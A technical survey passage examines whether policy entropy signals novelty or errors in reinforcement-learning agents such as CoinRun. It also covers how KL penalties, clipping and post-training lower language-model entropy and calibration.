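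They did examine the critic, the part of a PPO agent that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The ideal policy under an entropy bonus depends only on the action values and the bonus's coefficient α, so a coin that doesn't affect those values cannot change the policy's entropy at any α.

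However, the critic is only indirect evidence about the policy, because the two can learn different things. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic gave its highest values to positions just before it.

### A missing signal

Information about the coin seems never to have reached the CoinRun agent's score, which is a more basic problem than confounding. It needs a different remedy, because removing a confounder from a score that contains no signal does not make the score useful.

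The percentile thresholds rule out one simple explanation for the bad timing, that the entropy bonus changed entropy equally in training and test levels. If a larger bonus had doubled the agent's entropy at every step, the 80th percentile of the training scores would have doubled too, and the agent would have asked for help at the same steps.

The rate of asking supports the same conclusion. Trinh and colleagues found that a threshold set to flag a given percentage of training steps flagged nearly the same percentage of steps in the test levels. If this held exactly at every threshold, the detection rate would always equal the false alarm rate, and the AUROC for telling test steps from training steps would be 0.5. This understates what entropy could detect, because most steps in a changed level are ordinary running and jumping. Still, it means the overall distribution of scores barely differed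 between the training and test levels.

To find out where the information was lost, Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies on the changed levels to decide when to ask for help. Such training would be impossible in practice because the changed levels are supposed to be unforeseen. The policy that received the screen image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the first agent's internal features, taken from the layer just before the output, asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges.

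Both policies far outperformed entropy and random asking. Asking near ledges worked well because the coin often lay on one. But the second policy did not respond to the coin itself, which suggests that the agent's internal features did not represent it. If so, entropy could not have reflected the coin either, because it is computed from those features. This evidence is indirect, since the features might have contained information about the coin that was hard for the policy to extract.

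Deep SVDD is a novelty detector that scores inputs by their distance from a compact cluster of familiar ones. On raw images it barely beat the five action-based scores, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. On the agent's internal features it did about as well as asking at random, but the researchers found no link between its requests and the coin's appearance.

### Nineteen environments instead of one

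CoinRun is a single game, and moving the coin is an unusually subtle change. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on the coin study, therefore compared methods of asking for help in 19 environments in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*: three grid navigation tasks, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench, an agent faces tasks that are harder than its training tasks or contain unfamiliar objects, and it can hand control to an expert in exchange for a penalty. Each method's score is the reward minus the total penalty for help, summarized over a range of penalty sizes. CoinRun is one of the games, but in this benchmark its levels become harder and the coin stays in its usual place.

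Entropy was one of five scores computed from the agent's logits. None of the 23 methods compared was best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. As a group, the logit-based scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD, a more complicated novelty detector, in 10 of the 19 environments.

The logit-based scores worked best where danger and uncertainty coincided. In a grid task with deadly lava, the score based on the gap between the two highest action probabilities came close to the best achievable result, because the agent was confident on safe ground and uncertain at the lava's edge. In the robot-arm tasks, no practical method matched even the weakest help policy trained directly on the test tasks.

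YRC-Bench also offers a rough test of whether badly placed thresholds are the problem. The developer of a real agent cannot set thresholds on unforeseen tasks, so Danesh and colleagues set them in a simulation, using a deliberately undertrained agent as a stand-in for one facing unfamiliar tasks. They then chose the thresholds again using performance on the real test tasks. This made little difference in most environments, which suggests that level shifts were not the main problem there, although CoinRun and a game called Bossfight were notable exceptions.

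Replacing the threshold rule with a neural network trained on the test tasks brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. This suggests that the scores or the threshold rule were the greater limitation. But the researchers ran both checks only on the best method in each environment, which was often not entropy, so the result applies only loosely to entropy.

Danesh and colleagues also varied the inputs to the trained help policies. In 15 of 19 environments, policies given the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. They conclude that an agent trained only to perform tasks alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract. This agrees with the coin study and limits what any correction to entropy could achieve.

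### What benchmarks of novelty detection measure

Most benchmarks of novelty detection in reinforcement learning do not test policy entropy. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) changed physical quantities such as gravity in two simple control tasks, cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and pendulum, and corrupted the images in the video game Pong. The three scores they compared all measure disagreement, either between networks or between randomly altered copies of one network. An ensemble of separately trained networks did best on cartpole and Pong, but on pendulum it did worse than a method that randomly switches off parts of a single network.

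The headline figures overstate typical performance. The ensemble's best AUROC on cartpole, 0.993, came from the best of five trials with a pole four times its normal length, and the average over the five was 0.883. On pendulum, its best result was only 0.619. The researchers also selected changed environments in which the agent failed, so the benchmark leaves out novelty that the agent can handle.

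Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such tests are too easy in another way. Most add fresh random noise at every step or change a constant such as gravity, whereas many real faults persist and follow a pattern. For instance, a smudge on a robot's camera distorts every image in the same way. The researchers built tests in which noise is present from the start and only its pattern over time changes, so that each noise value begins to depend on earlier ones.

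The leading detector at the time, PEDM, predicts the next state with an ensemble of models and measures the error. On cartpole, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.0 for severe versions of the standard anomalies. When only the pattern of the sensor noise changed, its average AUROC over three tasks was 0.59. Like PEDM, policy entropy scores each step separately and ignores the history, which is one of the weaknesses that Nasvytis and colleagues criticize.

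They also argue that AUROC doesn't measure how long a detector takes to raise the alarm, so they report detection time as well. In the coin study, for example, an alarm at the right-hand wall could correctly identify many changed levels, and so have a good AUROC for whole episodes, but always come after the mistake.

Score drift during an episode can distort AUROC. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors against nine kinds of anomaly in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game. Many evaluations introduce a fault partway through an episode and compare scores before and after it. But scores often drift even without a fault, so later steps can look anomalous just because they are later. Evaluations can correct for this by running a fault-free twin of each episode from the same random seed and comparing scores at the same step.

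*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, tested 15 detectors in six environments. One detector's AUROC on LunarLander fell from 0.90 to 0.54 with matched times. On runs with no fault, eight of the 15 detectors still flagged a change at the step where a fault would have begun.

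Policy entropy is likely to show this artefact because it changes as an agent moves from an easy stretch to a difficult one. The PEOC test avoided the crudest version by comparing runs on different levels instead of earlier and later parts of one run. But if an agent gets stuck or dies early in new levels, its novel states will come from a different mix of points in a run than its familiar ones, which could raise or lower the AUROC.

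None of the 15 detectors in the follow-up used policy entropy, and the agents were of types that have no entropy bonus. The best detectors learned how the environment normally responds to an action and flagged departures. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gets competitive results with just two statistics, an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. Both results suggest that many anomalies are clearly detectable in the agent's observations, whether or not they affect its confidence.

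### The experiment that is missing

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that trained the same agent with several entropy coefficients and measured how well each version's entropy detects novelty. Langosco and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01 throughout, and neither CoinRun detection study varied it. The evidence also comes mainly from PPO agents that choose from a short list of actions. Sedlmeier and colleagues asked whether another algorithm would give different results. This question matters most for SAC, because its automatic tuning holds average entropy at a chosen target.

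The existing studies show that entropy is a weak detector in some trained agents and that new thresholds would not have fixed this in the two CoinRun tests. They do not show how much of the rank change in PEOC came from the bonus, from changed features or from successful generalization. They also do not show that a smaller bonus would have helped the agent that ignored the coin. It probably would not have, because the agent's features do not appear to represent the coin.

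An experiment that varies the entropy bonus coefficient would need to compare agents that earn similar rewards after similar amounts of training, because longer training alone came with a drop of 0.11 in PEOC's median AUROC. Every agent would also need to score the same pool of states, as the two PEOC snapshots did, because agents with different coefficients visit different states.

To separate level shifts from rank changes, researchers would need to report both the alarm rate at a fixed threshold and the AUROC for each coefficient. The formula for the ideal policy predicts some of both effects, but their size in a trained network has not been measured.

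## What do KL penalties and reward training do to a language model's entropy?

A language model begins as a base model, trained only to predict text. Developers then post-train it, often with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the updates make highly rewarded answers more likely. For chat, the scorer is usually another network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. For maths and programming, it can be a simple checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

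Reward training usually lowers entropy, often to a small fraction of its starting value. How far it falls depends on the size of the rewards and on several training settings, so two models that are equally good at a task can have very different entropy.

A model that pursues reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reward training. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models, multiplied by the KL coefficient, β. For a prompt x and possible answers y, training then maximizes

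J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the reward and π_ref is the reference model.

### The policy that a KL penalty favours

The best policy follows from almost the same calculation as for an entropy bonus. Define a candidate policy by reweighting the reference model:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r = β ln(π\*/π_ref) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

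J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*)

as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) sets out. As with the entropy bonus, the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

The penalty itself has two parts, which *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) separates in a short lemma:

−β KL(π‖π_ref) = β H(π) + β Σ_y π(y|x) ln π_ref(y|x)

A KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with coefficient β and a term that rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. Alone, the second term would put all the probability on the reference model's most likely answer, and the entropy bonus would spread it evenly over every possible answer. Their sum is highest when the model's distribution matches the reference model's. A KL penalty therefore holds entropy near the reference model's level, whether that level is high or low.

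Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* for treating training with a KL penalty as an update of beliefs, where the reference model is the starting belief and the reward is evidence. On that view, entropy after training measures the remaining uncertainty about which answer the reward favours, and the reward may track something other than truth.

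### Three answers and one reward

Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an entropy of 1.03 nats, and A earns a reward of 1 while B and C earn 0. At β = 1, A's weight becomes 0.5 × e, or 1.36, while B and C keep weights of 0.3 and 0.2. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11, and the entropy falls to 0.76 nats. At β = 0.1, A's weight becomes 0.5 × e¹⁰, or about 11,000. B and C then share less than 0.005% of the probability, and the entropy is about 0.0005 nats. The table adds three other patterns of reward.

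| Answers that earn a reward of 1 | Entropy at β = 1 | Entropy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.76 | 0.0005 |
| C only | 1.07 | 0.002 |
| A and B | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| All three, or none | 1.03 | 1.03 |

When all rewards are equal, every answer's weight grows by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized, so entropy stays at 1.03 nats for any β. When only C earns the reward, entropy rises slightly at β = 1, because the reward makes C, an unlikely answer, about as probable as the others. At β = 0.1, C takes nearly all the probability and entropy collapses.

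Entropy after training thus depends on how strongly the reward separates the answers, relative to β. The formula has no term for how familiar the prompt is. Training can also reverse the entropy ranking of two prompts. Suppose the reference model gives three answers to a second prompt equal probability, for an entropy of 1.10 nats, and only one of them earns a reward. At β = 0.1, training lowers this prompt's entropy to 0.001 nats. If all answers to the first prompt earn the same reward, its entropy stays at 1.03 nats.

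If the scorer is an accurate checker, low entropy on training prompts is justified, because training has made the model confident in correct answers. On other prompts, no reward has tied confidence to correctness, so whether low entropy still indicates a correct answer depends on what carries over from training. A model trained with a scorer that gave high scores to assured, well-organized answers might produce such an answer with low entropy even on a subject it has no information about.

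### Why the penalty does not keep answers varied

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* also proves that the optimal policy gives every answer some probability, as long as the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show how little protection this gives. They compare two answers under the optimal policy:

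ln(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = ln(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the higher-reward answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The lower-reward answer still has a nonzero probability, but one too small for it ever to be sampled in practice.

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model, whatever β is. So a correct solution that the reference model rarely generates stays rare compared with a correct one that it generates often.

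The remaining case is a rare answer with a higher reward. In one of their simulations, the reference model favours an answer with reward 0.75 over an answer with reward 1 by a factor of about 6.7. The formula predicts that the optimal policy switches its preference at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policies switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The two answers are nearly equally likely near that point, so lowering β first raises the entropy between them and then reduces it.

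GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, with the usual settings, the target that reinforcement learning trains a model toward has only one peak, so better optimization would bring the model closer to collapse. A common alternative explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes supervised training as minimizing a "forward" divergence, which encourages a model to cover all the good answers, and reinforcement learning as minimizing a "reverse" one, which lets it settle on a few. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible model can match a target with several peaks by minimizing either divergence.

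They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random, with equal reward for both. Across several values of β and random seeds, all runs but one collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. The formula predicts that 1 and 2 keep their original ratio, so if the base model wrote both with any regularity, the training process must have added to the collapse. When the researchers adjusted the rewards to favour whichever correct answer the reference model found less likely, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. A small change to the reward can therefore move the entropy of that choice from near zero to near ln 2 (0.69 nats).

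### How entropy falls during training

Some recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing expected reward, and that the penalty only opposes it. Without the penalty, any model that puts all its probability on the best-rewarded answers maximizes the objective. If many solutions reach the right number, a model that always writes the same one scores as well as a model that varies among them, so the entropy depends on the path training takes.

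In practice, entropy falls steeply during reward training. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. After the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. They fitted performance R to entropy H with the curve R = −a exp(H) + b, in which the model gains performance as it loses entropy.

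Their explanation rests on the advantage, which is how much better an answer scored than the model's average for that prompt. Updates raise the logits of tokens with positive advantages and lower those of tokens with negative ones. Raising the logit of an already likely token concentrates the distribution, while raising that of a rare token usually spreads it. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the result step by step. For small changes Δz in the logits,

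change in H ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz(a))

where Cov is the covariance over the model's own choice of token a. An ordinary policy-gradient update sets Δz(a) to η π(a) A(a), with learning rate η and advantage A. A variant called the natural policy gradient sets it to η A(a). In both cases, entropy falls if the likely tokens tend to have the high advantages.

In the three-answer example, entropy can fall or rise depending on which answer earns the reward. When only A earns it, the average reward is 0.5, the advantages are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and a small natural-gradient step lowers entropy by about 0.17η. When only C earns it, the advantages are −0.2, −0.2 and 0.8, and the same step raises entropy by about 0.12η. A competent model's most probable tokens are more often right than wrong, so entropy falls more than it rises.

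The formula explains falls in entropy better than it predicts them. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, recorded the covariance and the fall in entropy throughout five training runs. The rank correlations between them ranged from −0.20 to 0.05, although the theory predicts a strong positive relation. They suspect the optimizer causes the mismatch, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, while language models are normally trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients.

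Results from Jin and colleagues support a cruder version of the idea. Average token entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they updated the model only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 nats when they used only tokens with advantages of zero or less.

### Clipping lowers entropy even when rewards are random

Developers often train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. Like PPO, it limits how far each batch of answers can move the model. It does this using the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once that ratio rises above 1 + ε_high for a token with a positive advantage, or drops below 1 − ε_low for one with a negative advantage, the token stops contributing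 to the update. ε_high and ε_low are often both 0.2.

The rule affects likely and unlikely tokens differently, although it looks symmetrical. A token with a probability of 0.98 cannot reach the upper limit, because its probability would have to exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mostly restricts how much probability rare tokens can gain, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy by limiting their further decline.

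Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* by training models on random rewards. These rewards carry no information, so any steady change in entropy has to come from the training procedure. With both clipping limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The same happened with a KL penalty. An entropy monitor would indicate rising confidence in these models, although the rewards had taught them nothing about which answers were right.

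The proof assumes that one token usually has most of the probability, which is realistic for trained models. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. When Park and colleagues instead started from a network with random weights, whose output is nearly uniform, entropy stayed roughly constant.

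The proof also simplifies the optimizer, so they ran a matched test with AdamW and real rewards. They trained identical copies of a partly trained model for one more update, changing only the clipping. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016 nats, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005. Over longer training with real rewards, entropy still fell without the upper limit, but stayed higher than in the standard run. They attribute the remaining fall to the suppression of wrong lines of reasoning.

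### Entropy bonuses over a large vocabulary

An obvious remedy is the entropy bonus from earlier reinforcement learning, but it works less well for language models because nearly all of the vocabulary is wrong at any given position. If a model with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens is certain of the next token, moving 1% of the probability to one sensible alternative raises entropy to 0.056 nats. Spreading that 1% evenly over all the other tokens raises it to 0.17 nats, so the bonus is three times as large even though almost all of those tokens are nonsense. If the model did this at every position, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token answers would be free of stray tokens. A KL penalty avoids this problem because it heavily penalizes giving probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the reference model.

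The coefficient is also hard to set. Jin and colleagues note that a small coefficient has little effect and a large one makes entropy climb rapidly. In their runs, 0.001 slowed the collapse, while 0.002 made entropy rise continuously in the later stages.

A clamped entropy bonus avoids encouraging nonsense by computing entropy over only the likelier tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. Spreading probability over the other tokens therefore doesn't increase the bonus.

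An adaptive entropy bonus adjusts its coefficient during training. Jin and colleagues tested a version that applies the bonus only when average entropy is below a chosen floor, δ. At each step, the coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the floor and falls by the same amount if it is above. As with SAC's automatic tuning, average entropy ends up near a value the developer chose. With a floor of 0.2 nats, the model finished at 0.197 nats.

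Two other methods, both introduced by Cui and colleagues, work on individual tokens. Clip-Cov skips the updates for a small share of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance, while KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to such tokens. The documentation of *Recipe*, part of the open-source training library verl, reports that the two methods beat GRPO by an average of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an agent, Clip-Cov held entropy to a slow decline from about 0.73 to 0.64.

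### One model, many levels of entropy

Jin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much these choices matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, on about 17,000 problems with GRPO and no KL penalty, sampling 16 answers to each problem. Before training, its average token entropy on the training problems was 0.37 nats and its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems was 20.4%. The table shows the final results of some of the runs. Unless noted, each run used four updates per batch and clipping limits of 0.2.

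| Training setting | Final entropy (nats) | Average maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Looser lower limit (ε_low = 0.28) | 0.016 | 43.9% |
| Standard GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% |
| Tighter lower limit (ε_low = 0.12) | 0.047 | 42.2% |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0% |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| Adaptive bonus, floor of 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1% |
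| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% |
| Adaptive bonus, floor of 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Looser upper limit (ε_high = 0.28) | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |

Entropy varies by a factor of 60 while accuracy stays between 42% and 46%. The accuracy and entropy columns may describe slightly different versions of each model, since the researchers tested the version that did best on a validation set but measured entropy at the end of training. The gap in entropy is still far too large for entropy to be a measure of competence. An average answer from the model with the looser upper limit would trigger a monitor with a threshold of 0.3 nats, while an answer from the standard model would need about 17 times that model's usual entropy to trigger it.

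Clipping cannot be the only cause of the collapse, because entropy still fell by about two thirds with one update per batch. In that setting, the model being updated is the same one that wrote the answers, so the ratio is always 1 and clipping never applies. The choice of training problems also matters. In the same setting, a model trained on 616 problems from a few clusters of similar problems finished with an entropy of 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 for the full set, and its accuracy was one point higher.

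The adaptive run with the higher floor is evidence that a model can improve without losing entropy. Its floor was the model's entropy before training, and its accuracy more than doubled while entropy fluctuated around that level. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) also found that entropy is an ambiguous indicator of performance. One of its 7-billion-parameter models had almost no entropy from early in training but still solved 71% of a set of 500 maths problems. The accuracy of another, trained with Clip-Cov, fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers grew to the length limit.

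A model with low token entropy can still write many different texts, because the entropy of a whole answer is the expected sum of the entropies of its tokens. At 0.018 nats per token, a 500-token answer has 9 nats of entropy, the same as a uniform choice among about 8,000 texts. But variety does shrink as token entropy falls. Across runs with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, Jin and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.88 between entropy during training and the variety of word sequences in the answers.

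### Confidence in right and wrong answers

Jin and colleagues also compared the models' confidence in right and wrong answers at the same four coefficients, measuring it as the average log probability per token. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities. After standard GRPO, both probabilities had risen and the gap had narrowed. A coefficient of −0.001, which rewards low entropy, strengthened both effects, and the positive coefficients weakened them, 0.002 more than 0.001. Across the four models, the more entropy a model lost, the more overconfident it was.

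They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, and again found higher probabilities and a narrower gap. Training only on advantages of zero or more narrowed the gap further than standard GRPO did, while training only on advantages of zero or less left it wider.

They call the narrower gap miscalibration, but the gap concerns how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, which is different from calibration. A narrower gap also doesn't prove that the separation got worse, since halving every log probability would halve the gap and leave the AUROC unchanged. The comparison shows that a threshold set before training would fail, but we would need an AUROC to tell whether errors became harder to detect.

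### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

For novelty detection, it matters whether entropy falls equally on all inputs. If it falls more on the kind of problem the model trained on, the contrast with unfamiliar inputs could remain or even grow. The data contamination study mentioned earlier found such a difference between problems on which the model had earned rewards and problems it had never seen.

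Jin and colleagues also found that, during training on maths, entropy fell more on competition maths problems than on IF-Eval, a set of prompts that test whether a model follows instructions, in both the Qwen and the Llama model. But they measured entropy over prompt tokens, meaning how unsure the model is about each next token as it reads the question. GRPO updates the model only on answer tokens, so the change on prompts is a side effect of shared weights. The result does not show that entropy over answers, which most monitors use, follows the same pattern.

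They also reported each set's entropy as a fraction of its own starting value, so the size of the difference between the sets is unknown. Suppose entropy falls by 30% on the maths prompts and by 10% on the unfamiliar ones. If the maths prompts started at 0.8 nats and the unfamiliar ones at 1.0, the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.34 nats. If the maths prompts started at 1.5 nats instead, they would still have higher entropy than the unfamiliar ones after training, and a monitor would flag the wrong set.

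Even a clear contrast in entropy on prompts would be of little use for predicting errors. The average rank correlation between a prompt's entropy and the model's accuracy on it was 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.21 for the Llama model, whereas an error monitor relies on higher entropy going with lower accuracy. An entropy bonus with a positive coefficient also kept entropy on prompts higher during training.

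## Does entropy still flag errors after a language model has been post-trained?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the model's confidence against its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. Before post-training, the model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but afterwards they matched much less well.

Later studies found the same change in many other models. After post-training, models far more often give wrong answers with very high probability and almost no entropy, so a threshold chosen for the base model misses these errors. In most tests, wrong answers still tend to have higher entropy than right ones, but entropy only weakly separates the two among the most confident answers.

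### Calibration over meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single token, so its probability is easy to read. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured confidence on open questions by drawing 50 answers to each question at a sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They grouped the answers by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, for example, the confidence is 0.7.

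More than 650 evaluations covered models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using two sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, even those with less than a billion parameters. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which part of post-training affects calibration. The first was the base model. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict example answers to instructions. The third had gone through SFT and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better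 calibrated.

### Why prediction calibrates a model and reward does not

Base training and SFT both minimize cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the text that actually followed. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

Suppose a model is trained on many two-answer questions that it cannot tell apart, and the more popular answer is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the popular answer a probability of 0.7, its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696 nats. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673 nats, so training pushes the model's confidence towards its accuracy.

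Suppose training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that picks the popular answer with probability q gets an average reward of 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is 0.52 at q = 0.6, 0.54 at q = 0.7 and 0.60 at q = 1. The reward is highest when the model always gives the popular answer, so the entropy on these questions falls to zero although the model is wrong on 40% of them. A KL penalty would keep q below 1 by an amount that depends on β.

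Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated over meanings if and only if its loss cannot be reduced by raising or lowering the probability of the largest group of same-meaning answers according to the group's size. It is an assumption that base training finds all such improvements, and this assumption is plausible only if the model can estimate, before writing the first word, how its answers will divide among meanings.

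They tested this condition by training a small add-on to predict that division from the question alone. Across Qwen2.5 base models answering grade-school maths problems in three styles, calibration was better where the add-on predicted the division well.

### When the model reasons first

The condition usually fails when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the model can't predict its final answer to a hard maths problem in advance. Base models that were calibrated when they answered maths problems directly became underconfident when they reasoned first, whereas post-training usually makes models overconfident.

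On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a weak majority. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right number and the rest give various wrong ones, the measured confidence is 0.6, although the majority answer is nearly certain to be right. The entropy therefore overstates the risk for a system that takes the majority answer, but a system that samples one answer and acts on it does have a 40% chance of error.

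Post-trained models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on the grade-school problems and overconfident on harder, competition-style ones. Correcting the same model could therefore mean raising its confidence on one set of questions and lowering it on another.

These results concern calibration. Judging a monitor also requires a comparison between the scores of right and wrong answers.

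### Ten to 35 times as many confident errors

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. They scored each model's most likely answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This score is higher than the probability of the whole answer. For example, three tokens with a geometric mean of 0.95 have a joint probability of 0.86.

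The base models made between 38 and 104 errors with a score of 0.95 or more, and the post-trained models made between 560 and 2,061. Within each pair of base and post-trained models, the number of these errors rose 10- to 35-fold. But the number of confident right answers also rose. The table below, based on the published counts, gives the base model first and the post-trained model second in each cell.

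| Model | Right answers scoring 0.95 or more | Wrong answers scoring 0.95 or more | Errors among all answers scoring 0.95 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 20% → 45% | 0.9% → 10.5% | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% → 61% | 0.4% → 12.8% | 3% → 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% → 49% | 0.4% → 4.9% | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 13% → 45% | 0.6% → 4.8% | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25% → 70% | 1.0% → 16.5% | 4% → 23% |

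The last column matters most for a system that accepts every answer above 0.95 without review. With a base model, 3% or 4% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Switching to the post-trained version with the same threshold would raise that share to between 11% and 26%.

The other columns show that the scores still rank answers usefully. In every post-trained model, a right answer is at least four times as likely as a wrong one to reach 0.95. Even a score that records only whether an answer reaches 0.95 has an AUROC ranging from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.77 for Qwen3-14B. The full score would normally do better because it also ranks answers on the same side of the threshold.

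Much of the increase in confident errors is therefore consistent with a level shift. It is harder to tell whether the ranking also got worse, because a far larger share of answers passes a threshold of 0.95 in a post-trained model than in a base model. A fair test would compare error rates at thresholds that accept the same share of each model's answers, or report AUROC over all the questions.

The exact ratios are also uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. The Mistral base model has 97 confident errors in the main comparison but 63 in a breakdown by question set. Post-training lowers that model's accuracy in the main comparison but raises it in the breakdown. Both tables show a steep increase in confident errors after post-training.

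### The apparent collapse of semantic entropy

Huang and colleagues also report that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, close to chance, in post-trained ones, which include nearly every model that the public uses. Post-training can't generally destroy the signal on ordinary questions, however, because Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 in chat and instruction-tuned models.

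The AUROC of 0.51 is probably due to how the questions were selected. It appears in an analysis of confident errors, in which the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that a model had got wrong with a score of at least 0.95. In 68% of these cases, the model kept repeating the same false answer. The paper does not specify which questions were used to calculate the AUROC. If they were only questions with confident answers, the test left out the low-confidence errors that entropy detects best.

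A separate test in the paper supports this reading. It used 500 right and 500 wrong answers per model, all scoring at least 0.95. Self-consistency, which measures how often repeated samples agree, had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B, close to the 0.51 for semantic entropy. On the same answers, the entropy of the model's output distribution had AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73, respectively.

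Entropy can succeed where sampling fails because it uses the exact probabilities. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.97 on another, with the rest on a single alternative each time. The entropies are 0.056 and 0.135 nats. Ten samples would all agree 90% of the time on the first question and 74% on the second, so sampling would usually give both questions the same score.

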